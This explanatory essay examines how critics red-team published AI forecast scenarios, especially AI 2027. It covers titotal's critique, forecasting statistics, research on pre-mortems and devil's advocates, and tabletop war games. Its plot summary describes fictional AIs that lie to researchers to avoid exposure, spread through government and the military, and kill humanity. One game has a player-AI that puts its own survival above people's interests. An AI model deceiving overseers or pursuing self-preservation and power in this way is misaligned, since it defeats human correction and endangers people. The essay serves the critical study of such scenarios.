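# Red-teaming and adversarial critique of published AI future scenarios

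## What does it mean to red-team a published AI scenario?

Red-teaming means attacking a plan, an argument or a story about the future to find its weak points. AI companies also use the word for a different activity, testing models for unsafe outputs. In June 2025 a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, red-teamed AI 2027, a widely read story about how superhuman AI might arrive within a few years. He showed that one of the growth curves behind the story's dates rises without limit at the same moment whether today's AI systems can do tasks that take a person 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The authors paid him $500 for mistakes he found in their model, but *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* kept the conclusion that 2027 was a date to take seriously.

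Who came out ahead in that exchange depends on what the authors had claimed in the first place.

### What people claim when they publish a scenario

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story about the future, offered as a serious guess at what could happen. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) present *AI 2027* as a "best guess" aimed at predictive accuracy, not as a recommendation. In an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun (jasmi.news, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*), lead author Daniel Kokotajlo says that most fiction writers want to entertain or prove a point, whereas he was trying to guess what would happen. He remembers an early scenario-writing workshop where some participants wrote timelines with dated events and others wrote a day in the life of a character in 2035. A dated timeline is much easier to prove wrong, because readers can compare it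 with later events.

A prescriptive scenario is a story, with dates, that shows what its authors think should be done rather than what they expect. The AI 2027 team published one called AI 2040: Plan A in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a call for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China. The objection "Governments would never do that" is serious for a forecast but weaker against a recommendation, though a critic can still ask whether the plan would work if governments tried it.

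The claims behind a contest entry depend on the organisers' brief. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, has asked contestants for hopeful futures, which need not be likely. titotal himself entered a scenario called "Slopworld" in a contest run by the AI 2027 team, and said it was not a forecast. A critic who attacks such an entry as improbable has misread it.

### AI 2027 in brief

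The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it livelier. In the project's summary of the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its AI research. Early in 2027 those systems automate coding, and China, which has fallen behind, steals the company's model. Each generation of AI helps build the next, and within the year the systems surpass human experts and acquire goals nobody intended. Researchers discover that the AI has been lying to them about work that could expose it, and the news leaks. A small group of executives and officials must then decide whether to slow down with China only months behind. In the "race" ending they continue, and the AI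 spreads through the government and the military, directs a huge build-up of robots, and kills humanity with a bioweapon in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending the company switches to a design whose reasoning people can monitor and builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee, which uses its power mostly well.

AI Futures Project's *Research* page lists five research supplements to the story, covering computing power, timelines (when AI will code better than any human), takeoff (how quickly superintelligence follows), the goals AI systems end up with, and security against theft. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander credits the supplements with turning a "cool story" into a contribution to a research debate.

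The story and its supplements are less closely linked than that suggests. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that the computing forecast went more or less directly into the story. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, and moving the story's dates to fit them would have taken a lot of rewriting, so those two supplements mainly explain the authors' reasoning. Refuting the timelines model does not refute the story, because the date came first from Kokotajlo's own judgement in 2024. For the same reason, the model gives the date less independent support than a reader might assume.

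### Why "this exact story is unlikely" is a weak objection

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is then 0.8^10, or about 11%. Critics often end their argument with this point. Kokotajlo readily accepts it. He told Sun that the probability of literally this scenario is "extremely small" and shrinks with every claim he adds.

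But a story with an 11% chance of being right at every step can still be the best guess available. If each of the ten steps can go only two ways, there are 1,024 possible stories. A story that differs from the original only at one named step has a probability of 0.8 to the ninth power times 0.2, or about 2.7%, if the other steps keep their 80% odds. That is a quarter of the original's probability. If the steps are independent, the original also has about a 68% chance of getting at least eight steps right, and a story that did so would have been quite useful to read in advance.

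In a real scenario the steps are not independent, so a critic should look for the ones that the rest depend on. AI 2027 has Vice President Vance winning the 2028 election, but Kokotajlo says that his team simply picked a best guess, and little in the story changes if someone else wins. If AI systems turn out to be unable to speed up AI research, however, almost nothing after early 2027 would happen as described. The assumption that they can is a load-bearing premise, one whose failure changes the scenario's main conclusion and not just a detail. A conclusion can never be more probable than a premise it requires, but if many different stories lead to it, it can be far more probable than any one of them. Critics should therefore focus on the probability of the conclusion, since the probability of one story is a poor guide to it.

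Lifland himself also points out that the likeliest single path is too tame to be typical. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of some very strange event. A writer who puts down the likeliest outcome for every month will never include one, but the chance of at least one over two years is 1 minus 0.97 to the 24th power, or about 52%. Lifland thinks AI 2027 was probably too tame and should have contained more surprises, though he notes that each surprise is improbable on its own and gives critics an easy target.

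Added detail can make a scenario seem more likely to readers, even though it can't raise the scenario's probability. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy. People rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone, which can't be right because every case of "A and B" is also a case of A. In a 1983 paper, they described asking two groups of professional analysts at a forecasting conference about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, because the invasion supplied a reason for the break and made it easy to picture.

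AI 2027 is open to the same effect. A story in which spies steal a model one morning in February is more persuasive than a bare claim that two countries will race to build dangerous AI. Lifland says that part of the attraction of a scenario was that it feels more real than an abstract argument. A story can also carry new arguments, which are a good reason for readers to change their minds, but it is hard for readers to tell whether they were persuaded by the arguments or by how real the story felt. Kokotajlo's remedy is to write more stories, so that readers see a branching tree. Lifland similarly says that AI 2027 has two endings because a single ending might have made the authors seem more confident than they were.

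### Five kinds of objection

Critics of a scenario can be doing at least five different things, each with an example from AI 2027 or the model behind it.

- A false load-bearing premise: the story needs about a year to go from automated coding to superintelligence, so if slow experiments or scarce chips stretch that year to ten, neither ending arrives on schedule.
- An internal contradiction: run backwards, the timelines model implied that researchers with early AI tools had worked more slowly than researchers with none, which the model's own definitions rule out.
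- An actor who fails to respond: OpenBrain's American rivals trail by months and do little about it, whereas AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) depicts two competitors only one month behind.
- Unsupported numbers: in one branch of the model each doubling of AI ability takes 10% less effort than the last, and the authors later wrote that they had not spent much time considering other curves.
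- Misleading presentation: the title names a year that many readers took for the date by which the authors thought superhuman AI more likely than not.

Different objections to a scenario call for different evidence. A reader can demonstrate a contradiction from the text alone, whatever their views on AI. An objection to a premise is a claim about the world and may take years to settle. If a number lacks support, readers have no reason to trust it, but it may still be right. An objection to presentation can be entirely correct without changing the forecast.

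### The most likely year and the middle year

The complaint about the title turns on a distinction that trips up many readers. The modal year is the single most likely year for an event. The median year is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. In a lopsided distribution they differ. These invented figures show one forecaster's beliefs about when some milestone will arrive:

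| Year | Chance of arriving that year | Chance of having arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 25% | 35% |
| 2028 | 20% | 55% |
| 2029 | 15% | 70% |
| 2030 | 10% | 80% |
| After 2030 | 20%, over many years | 100% |

The modal year is 2027 and the median year is 2028. This forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year and still put the odds at almost two to one that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of that year. Forecasts of AI progress tend to have a median later than the mode, because an event cannot come earlier than today but can come very late.

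Kokotajlo was in roughly this position when AI 2027 came out. At the launch, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the project, though 2027 remained his modal year. Other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", and admitted that changing the date would also have been annoying. In November 2025 the team added a note about modes and medians to the scenario's front page to prevent misunderstandings. Lifland has since accepted that the name helped fix attention on that one year. I think the critics had a point, even though Alexander had disclosed the facts from the start.

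Critics and authors can also misread medians. In the AXRP interview, Lifland puts his median for an "automated coder" (roughly, AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers) at about 2032, and his median for AI that beats top experts at practically all mental work at about 2035. His median for the gap between them is about 1.25 years, not the three years that subtracting the dates suggests. The wait for the automated coder and the wait from then until the second milestone both have a long tail of very slow outcomes, and when a forecaster adds two such waits, the median of the total exceeds the sum of the two medians. Medians can also move earlier as well as later. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

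### How critics attack, and how authors answer

Some practices suit a draft that its authors can still change. In a pre-mortem, people assume that the forecast has failed and write down why. An assigned dissenter, or devil's advocate, is given the job of arguing against the scenario, while an authentic dissenter argues against it because they disbelieve it. In a review round, the authors send the draft to outsiders for comment. In a tabletop exercise, people play out the story in the roles of governments, companies or AI systems. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page explains that its exercise starts in April 2027 because that is the last point in the story that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction.

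Other practices begin after publication. A critic can write a structured rebuttal that addresses the argument piece by piece, as titotal did. Critics can also build a rival scenario that starts from the same point but uses different assumptions, so that readers can see which assumption changes the outcome. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together and agree beforehand on what they dispute and what evidence would count. Contests, bounties and bets use money to try to draw out objections that nobody would otherwise write down.

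Whatever the red-teaming method, authors can absorb an objection, concede it in part, or reject it, and the dispute over the timelines model includes all three responses. Authors absorb an objection when they change the work. The model's authors did this when they fixed a fault titotal had found in how it handled AI's help with research, which moved one median by about nine months. Authors concede in part when they grant the point but keep the conclusion, as these authors did when they agreed that many different curves fit the past data but continued to forecast. Authors reject an objection when they give a reason for not accepting it. These authors rejected titotal's finding about the starting point because, they argued, anyone who assumes weaker AI today should also assume slower progress today, which does push the forecast date later. These labels describe how the authors responded, and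 a rejected objection may still turn out to be the most important one.

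## Do pre-mortems and assigned dissenters find real faults?

Pre-mortems and assigned dissenters are among the easiest ways to attack a draft scenario, since a team can use either in an afternoon without outside help. In decades of tests, mostly on students and managers, researchers have found fairly consistently that pre-mortems lower people's confidence in a plan, and that groups with a devil's advocate make better decisions than groups that simply seek agreement. Far fewer experiments check whether the objections people raise are correct, which is what AI scenario writers most need to know.

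### How a pre-mortem works

A post-mortem explains a death after it has happened. The psychologist Gary Klein turned the idea around for project teams, so that they explain a failure while they can still prevent it. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, sets out the steps:

1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes everyone works alone, writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, including reasons they would normally keep to themselves as impolitic.
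4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager. Nobody repeats a reason, and the team continues until it has recorded them all.
5. After the session the project manager goes through the list, looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

In an ordinary review, the leader asks what might go wrong, and anyone who answers risks looking disloyal. Participants in a pre-mortem assume the plan has already failed, so a sharp objection makes the speaker look clever. McDermott (2023), who attended one of Klein's sessions as a new graduate, remembers feeling pressure to say something insightful to show that she belonged.

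In most of Klein's examples, someone knew about a problem but hadn't mentioned it. One team was preparing software for military planners of air campaigns. A member who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the pre-mortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster shortcut but had been reluctant to bring it up. In a pre-mortem of a scenario forecast, the leader would announce that several years have passed and the scenario has proved badly wrong.

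### What the 30% figure measures

Klein cites one paper in support of the method, published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that people who imagine an event has already happened become 30% better able to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". Consultants and bloggers have repeated the figure since.

Collins's *The premortem* points out that Mitchell and colleagues found people produced about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good, so the extra ones may be padding, and the experiment gives no basis for saying that people identified reasons "correctly".

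Mitchell and colleagues also varied whether the event lay in the past or the future, and they attributed the difference to certainty rather than to looking backwards. The reasons differed in kind as well as number, since people who took the outcome as certain more often named particular events that could have led to it. This may help a critic of a scenario, because "the company could not get enough chips in 2027" is easier to check than "progress might be slower". But specific reasons are also more vivid, which can distort the probabilities people derive from them.

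### Lower confidence

Later experimenters mostly measured confidence. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 university students, split across five experimental conditions, to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. Collins reports that confidence in the plan fell about twice as far among students who did a pre-mortem as among those who listed pros and cons or only cons. After the students proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

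Nobody carried out the plan, so we don't know how good it was or whether the fall in confidence was an improvement. A technique that made people gloomy about every plan would have done just as well on this measure. For the same reason, it is unclear whether confidence recovered because the students had repaired the plan or because they had reassured themselves.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar fall in confidence with 53 students and a cybersecurity plan that gave people five days to change a password. Students who imagined failure lost more confidence than students who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, 43 students did pre-mortems either alone or in groups, and confidence did not differ significantly between the two. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, but the result is somewhat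 encouraging for an author who has no team.

The experiments closest to forecasting gave less encouraging results. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) describes three preregistered studies and a pilot, conducted with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer on a total of 2,345 participants. In the two largest studies, people predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results and earned money according to the outcome. Some imagined that they had done badly and explained why, while others imagined doing well. Some studies also included people who imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or who did no exercise.

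The pre-mortem reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it led people to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck, instead of their own skill or effort. When participants then had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing more research or updating a prediction, those who had done a pre-mortem were no more likely than the others to take it.

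People who write AI scenarios may have the same habit. It is easier to write "a war over Taiwan cut off the supply of chips" than "we chose our growth curve without seriously considering others", though the AI 2027 team later admitted something close to the latter. Outsiders have less reason to spare the writers, so a pre-mortem among the writers alone will probably be weakest at finding faults in their own reasoning.

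### Did the extra reasons include the right ones?

Testing whether a pre-mortem finds real faults requires a plan whose faults are already known. Gallop, Willy and Bischoff used such a plan in a 2016 experiment with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, whose procedure Collins describes. They randomly assigned people to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Every team then had 45 minutes with the same plan, to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The plan came from a historical case, so the researchers knew which problems its real planners had missed.

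A panel of senior faculty scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. A risk counted as "quality" only if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more of these risks and proposed better changes to the plan. They were also better at naming the surprising, potentially catastrophic problems that had arisen in the real case. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, the thesis behind the experiment, explains that such risks matter most because a team unknowingly accepts any risk it fails to identify.

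This is much better evidence than a count of reasons or a drop in confidence, but it concerns one engineering plan and compares the pre-mortem with brainstorming, which is a weak baseline. An experienced critic reading the plan alone might have done better than either method.

A team may identify the right problem in a pre-mortem and still not fix it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, 68 people in all, through pre-mortems held early in a year-long project. On average, each team listed 17.8 distinct reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity, including too many levels and too much branching, was among the main reasons, yet surprisingly few teams scaled back their designs. Scenario writers face the same temptation to change nothing when a critic attacks a part of the story they are fond of.

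Practitioners are more enthusiastic about pre-mortems than the experiments justify. EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 pre-mortems held over almost eight years at Savannah River, a nuclear site, and concluded that they had greatly improved risk identification. In an article for the Atlantic Council, a former leader of a Pentagon red team recalls that in about two dozen reviews of military concepts, a pre-mortem always taught the team something new. These practitioners know their projects far better than a student knows a flu plan, but they were judging a method they had chosen themselves, and they had no comparison group to show what another kind of review would have found.

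### When imagining failures makes them seem too likely

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades scoring political experts' predictions. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he also tested whether working through scenarios improves such predictions. Experts considered different ways a country's future might unfold, such as whether Quebec would leave Canada, and then gave each possibility a probability. Exactly one of the possibilities had to come true, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%, but after the scenario exercises they added up to considerably more.

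A detailed path to an outcome makes the outcome easier to imagine, much as in the conjunction fallacy, and the experts raised their estimate for each outcome without lowering their estimates for the others to match. Tetlock found the problem was worse among "foxes", experts who draw on many ideas, than among "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. Foxes are the better forecasters elsewhere in the book, but here their open-mindedness hurt them because they saw merit in too many stories.

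A pre-mortem asks people to imagine many paths to failure, which can lead them to overestimate its probability. Suppose a scenario can fail in five independent ways, each with a true probability of 10%. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If the team imagines each failure vividly and raises its estimates to 20%, the figure becomes 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. The team would then wrongly conclude that the scenario is more likely to fail than not, without any new evidence.

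The mistake is also harder to notice than in Tetlock's experiments, because several things can go wrong with the same scenario, so the probabilities of separate failures can correctly add up to more than 100%. One way to avoid this problem is to estimate how likely each failure is to be the *first* to break the scenario. Only one can come first (ties aside), so those probabilities, plus the probability that nothing on the list breaks the scenario, must total 100%.

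Long lists can distort judgement in the other direction. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, had students list either three or twelve thoughts about success or failure before a real exam. Listing twelve thoughts about failure had much the same effect on their expectations as listing three about success. People seem to take the difficulty of thinking of twelve ways to fail as a sign that failure is unlikely. Klein's procedure partly avoids this by dividing the work among the group. The game developers' long lists came to fewer than three distinct reasons per person.

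People's confidence after a pre-mortem depends partly on how vivid the imagined failures were and how hard they were to list, and neither is evidence of whether the forecast is right. The list of reasons for failure is more useful because a team can investigate each one. The team can estimate the chance of failure separately, ideally both before and after the exercise.

### Devil's advocates against consensus

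Experiments on assigned dissent go back further. In *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, Fjermestad counts 52 studies in the fifty years after Richard Mason's 1969 paper on dialectical inquiry. In devil's advocacy, a person or subgroup criticises a proposal and the group tries to repair it. In dialectical inquiry, a subgroup builds a competing proposal from opposite assumptions, and the group debates the two. A critic who writes a rival version of a scenario does something similar to dialectical inquiry.

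In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with ordinary consensus. MBA students worked in groups on a business case, and judges rated the quality of their recommendations and of the assumptions they identified. Groups using either technique did better than consensus groups on both measures, and dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more accepting of the group's decision.

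Clever individual members do not fully explain the result. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups using either conflict technique produced better recommendations and assumptions than their own members had produced on average when working alone, while consensus groups did not. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers over several sessions, and the conflict techniques again outperformed consensus.

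Researchers disagree over which technique is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex, loosely defined planning task. The groups that used devil's advocacy produced the better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 finding, but took longer over their plans.

Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise it as finding that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. Schwenk mainly compared devil's advocacy with an "expert" approach, in which decision-makers receive a recommendation and no organised criticism of it. Valacich and Schwenk write in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that past research showed both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry beat such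 an approach.

These comparisons give good reason to appoint a devil's advocate when the alternative is no criticism, but they don't show that a devil's advocate is as good as a critic who really disagrees.

### Does it matter whether the dissenter believes it?

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared sincere dissent with assigned dissent while keeping the arguments the same. She describes the first experiment in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). Participants in groups of four discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant saw arguments attributed to the other three, which the experimenters had written in advance. Two of the three favoured low compensation, as the participant did. The third either agreed or argued for high compensation. When the third dissented, participants learned either that this was a real opinion or that the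 experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Afterwards, participants wrote down their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted these thoughts and separated original ones from paraphrases of what others had said. The devil's advocate tended to prompt thoughts that defended the participant's initial view. The sincere dissenter used identical words but did more to make people consider several sides of the issue.

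One possible explanation was that participants didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought. In a follow-up published in 2001, Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers therefore tested three versions, in which the devil's advocate's real position was unknown, known to match the assigned argument, or known to contradict it. They also counted the solutions participants proposed and rated their quality, whereas the earlier experiment had looked only at thoughts. Authentic dissent, in which someone made the argument unprompted, beat all three versions, even the one in which the devil's advocate was known to believe the argument.

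In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth attributes the difference to how listeners react. Listeners are puzzled when someone who has seen the same facts really disagrees with them. They can't argue in the same way with someone playing a role, because there is no belief to challenge or change. They can also feel that they have done their duty by hearing the other side out, and then return to their original view.

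Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found a similar gap with different measures. They studied what information 201 employees and managers, working in groups, sought after forming an initial opinion. Groups usually prefer information that supports that opinion. Genuine disagreement among members reduced this bias more than an appointed devil's advocate did, partly because disagreement left the group less confident.

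*Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates, one of whom was the correct choice. The researchers divided the information so that nobody could identify the best candidate alone. When all three members began by preferring the same wrong candidate, they hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members began with different preferences succeeded more often, even when all their preferences were wrong. A mistaken dissenter can therefore still be useful, because the disagreement gets people to share what they know.

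De Dreu and Weingart note that the benefit breaks down quickly once conflict becomes intense, which is a reason for caution in arguments about AI that take place largely on social media.

### Does an assigned role protect people?

Defenders of the devil's advocate reply that sincere dissent is no use if nobody dares voice it. A junior researcher may think the director's forecast is absurd and say nothing. If the director asks her to attack it, she can say what she thinks and explain her criticism as part of the assignment. Klein similarly defends the pre-mortem as a way to make it safe for knowledgeable and worried people to speak up.

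There is little evidence against this reply. In a popular account that draws on Nemeth's work, Varol (2018) reports that groups rated assigned and authentic dissenters about equally likeable. If so, the assigned role did not make dissenters better liked. But participants in a laboratory don't decide one another's promotions, and being disliked for an hour has no consequences for them.

Nemeth's design also doesn't test the main point of the reply, which is that many objections never get made unless the dissenter is protected. Her experimenters wrote the dissenting arguments, so the dissent always appeared, and her results only show how listeners respond to it. Both sides can be right, in which case it makes sense to find people who already doubt the forecast and assign them the role of dissenter. Her follow-up suggests that assigning the role still loses some of the benefit of dissent, but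 less than if the doubters keep quiet.

Critics of published scenarios have other forms of protection. titotal criticised AI 2027 under a pseudonym and had no position on the team to lose, and his disagreement was plainly his own. Silence is a greater problem before publication, when the readers are mostly the authors' colleagues and friends.

### Language models as dissenters

A language model can serve as an assigned dissenter because it can argue against any position on request and has no career at risk. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with groups that made decisions with the help of an AI system's recommendation. A language model argued against either the recommendation or the group's majority view. The study found evidence that arguing against the recommendation could help groups rely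 on it more appropriately, following good advice and resisting bad advice. Adding the language model usually did not increase people's reported workload by much.

In 2025 Soohwan Lee and colleagues proposed a system that bears directly on the protection argument. A language model plays devil's advocate in a group chat and presents the views of members in the minority without revealing whose they are. Someone in the group then actually holds the objection, although the others may not know that.

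Nemeth's explanation is a reason to expect people to discount a model's objections, since they know it would have argued the opposite just as readily. That matters less when people can check an objection, such as that a scenario uses more chips in June than it allowed for in May, because they don't have to rely on the model's sincerity. Plausible objections about the pace of research could do more harm, because a model can produce dozens in a minute and someone has to work out which are any good.

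### How far the results carry over to AI scenarios

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, and the participants had no expert knowledge of the subject and no reputation at stake. People who write and critique AI scenarios often have both, and they argue for months. Experts may raise better objections than students, but they may also defend their positions harder.

The larger difference is how anyone can tell whether an objection was right. In the torpedo experiment, objections could be checked against a historical record, and the job candidates had a correct ranking. For the business cases, judges rated the quality of the recommendations directly, and they could have favored ones that merely sounded thorough. There is no record yet to check a forecast about superintelligence against, and judges would bring their own views about AI to the ratings.

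The results therefore apply best to faults that a reader can confirm today, such as a contradiction, an arithmetical slip or an unstated assumption. A pre-mortem or a dissenter only has to get someone to notice these and point them out. For claims about how quickly AI will improve, the experiments support using both methods to collect possibilities, but give much less reason to expect a more accurate forecast.

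Prescriptive scenarios are closer than forecasts to the original use of pre-mortems. Klein's teams were trying to make a project succeed, and could change the plan once they saw how it might fail. AI 2040: Plan A can also change its plan if a critic shows how a government might cheat. Forecasters can't prevent the failure and can only change the story, add a branch or lower a probability.

There may also be a quicker way to make forecasters less sure of themselves. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence. But such training doesn't produce objections, so a scenario's authors can't learn from it which premises to doubt.

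## What can reviewers catch before a scenario is published?

Kokotajlo and colleagues say that more than 100 people gave feedback on AI 2027 before its release, including dozens of experts on AI governance and dozens on the technical side, and that about 25 tabletop exercises informed the story. Two months after publication, titotal still found faults in the timelines model behind it. Outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers missed these faults or someone noticed them and the authors didn't act, because the authors have not published the comments.

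### How the authors tested AI 2027

The authors wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped it all and started again. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. After they finished the ending in which AI kills everyone, it took them several attempts to write a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises.

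While drafting its scenario, the AI Futures Project posted an invitation on its website for anyone interested in reviewing it to get in touch. About 80 reviewers later agreed to be named. Many work on AI risk, but the list includes Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that human-level AI is near. Kokotajlo has said that Marcus read a draft and liked it, as did Dean Ball, a policy writer who had expected slower progress than Kokotajlo did. Ball had already written an article for *Time* with Kokotajlo in October 2024. The two reviewers' approval is hard to interpret, because a sceptic can enjoy a story and think it well argued while rejecting its central assumption, and readers can't see what either man wrote about the draft.

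Little is publicly known about what the feedback changed. The project has said that its two endings drew on what tended to happen in the exercises. David Abecassis, who contributed ideas early on, wrote an alternative branch that the authors link to from their site. Kokotajlo has also described how the team's own research shaped the plot. For example, an early version of the supplement on AI goals led the authors to give the story's AIs goals, such as gaining power, that help with almost any other goal. But none of these accounts connects a specific passage to a reviewer's objection.

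Even the authors may struggle to make that connection. Kokotajlo and Lifland reconstructed the history from memory and couldn't recall how much their takeoff research had changed the pace of the story's milestones. A record does seem to exist, because Oliver Habryka, whose organisation built the website, has mentioned comments in Google Docs and about ten versions of the text.

### How players attack a story

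A scenario's author can make every character do what the plot needs. A tabletop exercise removes that control by giving each part to a player with their own goals. If the plot needs a rival company to do nothing while the leader pulls ahead, the person playing the rival may instead lobby the president, poach researchers or leak a secret to a newspaper. When several groups of players refuse to make a move the author wrote for them, the author has reason to doubt that the real actors would make it.

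The AI Futures Project uses a loose format called a matrix game. Players say what their character does and what effect they expect it to have. If others disagree, everyone steps out of character for a short discussion, and then the facilitators make a ruling. A game takes about four hours and works for 8 to 14 people.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who had also reviewed the draft of AI 2027, describes playing the AI in one of these games. He played with about a dozen people, including one in the role of US president and one representing the entire AI safety community. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and the AI grew more capable as the game went on. A dice roll determined the AI's values, and the result required Adler to choose its survival whenever that conflicted with what was right for people. The players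 were otherwise free to pursue their characters' interests, so the game didn't have to finish at either of the endings in AI 2027.

The players could not change the speed of AI progress, though, which was set to match AI 2027. The project's exercises also begin when a company has already built a superhuman coder. A player who thinks that AI won't speed up research nearly that fast can't make a move that challenges this assumption. The exercise therefore tests how people might respond to very rapid progress, but it doesn't test the assumption about speed on which the scenario depends. It is also a weak test of what a superintelligence could do because, as Adler points out, his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be.

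The games end in many ways. The AI Futures Project reports that players always launch cyberattacks, sometimes invade Taiwan and in a few cases start a third world war. An author can be somewhat more confident about an event that happens no matter who plays, as long as the rules didn't make it likely.

### Lessons from 43 games

Intelligence Rising is a similar game with a longer published record. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams of players represent the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. Each team chooses its moves without seeing the others', and the facilitator then works out what happens.

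Some of the patterns fit AI 2027 well. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. No team that was ready to deploy the most advanced AI chose to wait because of safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game and many players knew the risks. Some players paused development earlier, which often led to better outcomes. These results make AI 2027's slowdown ending look somewhat optimistic, because its leading company steps back late in the race.

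Other patterns fit the story less well. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn, whereas AI 2027 has one American company clearly ahead of its domestic rivals. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it, so an author who has the losing side accept defeat needs to explain why.

Players also resisted the idea that a single company could grow rich enough to "capture the future". Gruetzemacher and colleagues weren't sure whether the players were being realistic about markets or failing to imagine something outside their experience, despite the precedent of the East India Company in the 1700s. An author can use this kind of resistance to find claims that need checking, but someone still has to work out whether the players are right.

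### Who plays and who writes the rules

The three facilitators helped design Intelligence Rising, ran the games and co-wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that this may have pushed the stories in particular directions. They partly built some of the findings into the rules. For example, they report that governments usually react too slowly, but they had designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They also made AI progress faster than they expected it to be, so that players would take the possibility seriously, and later found that this pace was surprisingly accurate.

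The players were a fairly narrow group as well. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in the UK, 7 in the United States and 8 entirely online, and none of the others were in China. The mostly Western players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one. They were also less comfortable in Chinese roles, so this result mainly reflects how Westerners interested in AI imagine Chinese officials would behave.

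Facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the games, which means many of the lessons come from memory. They also had to make rulings on the spot. One player of the AI Futures game complained that the outcome of a creative strategy depended on how much time the facilitator had to think about it.

Organisers of such exercises can at least publish what happened. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one exercise at RAND, an American research institute. Participants played senior US security officials who had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The AI Futures Project's website gives only general impressions of its games.

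### Asking a panel of experts

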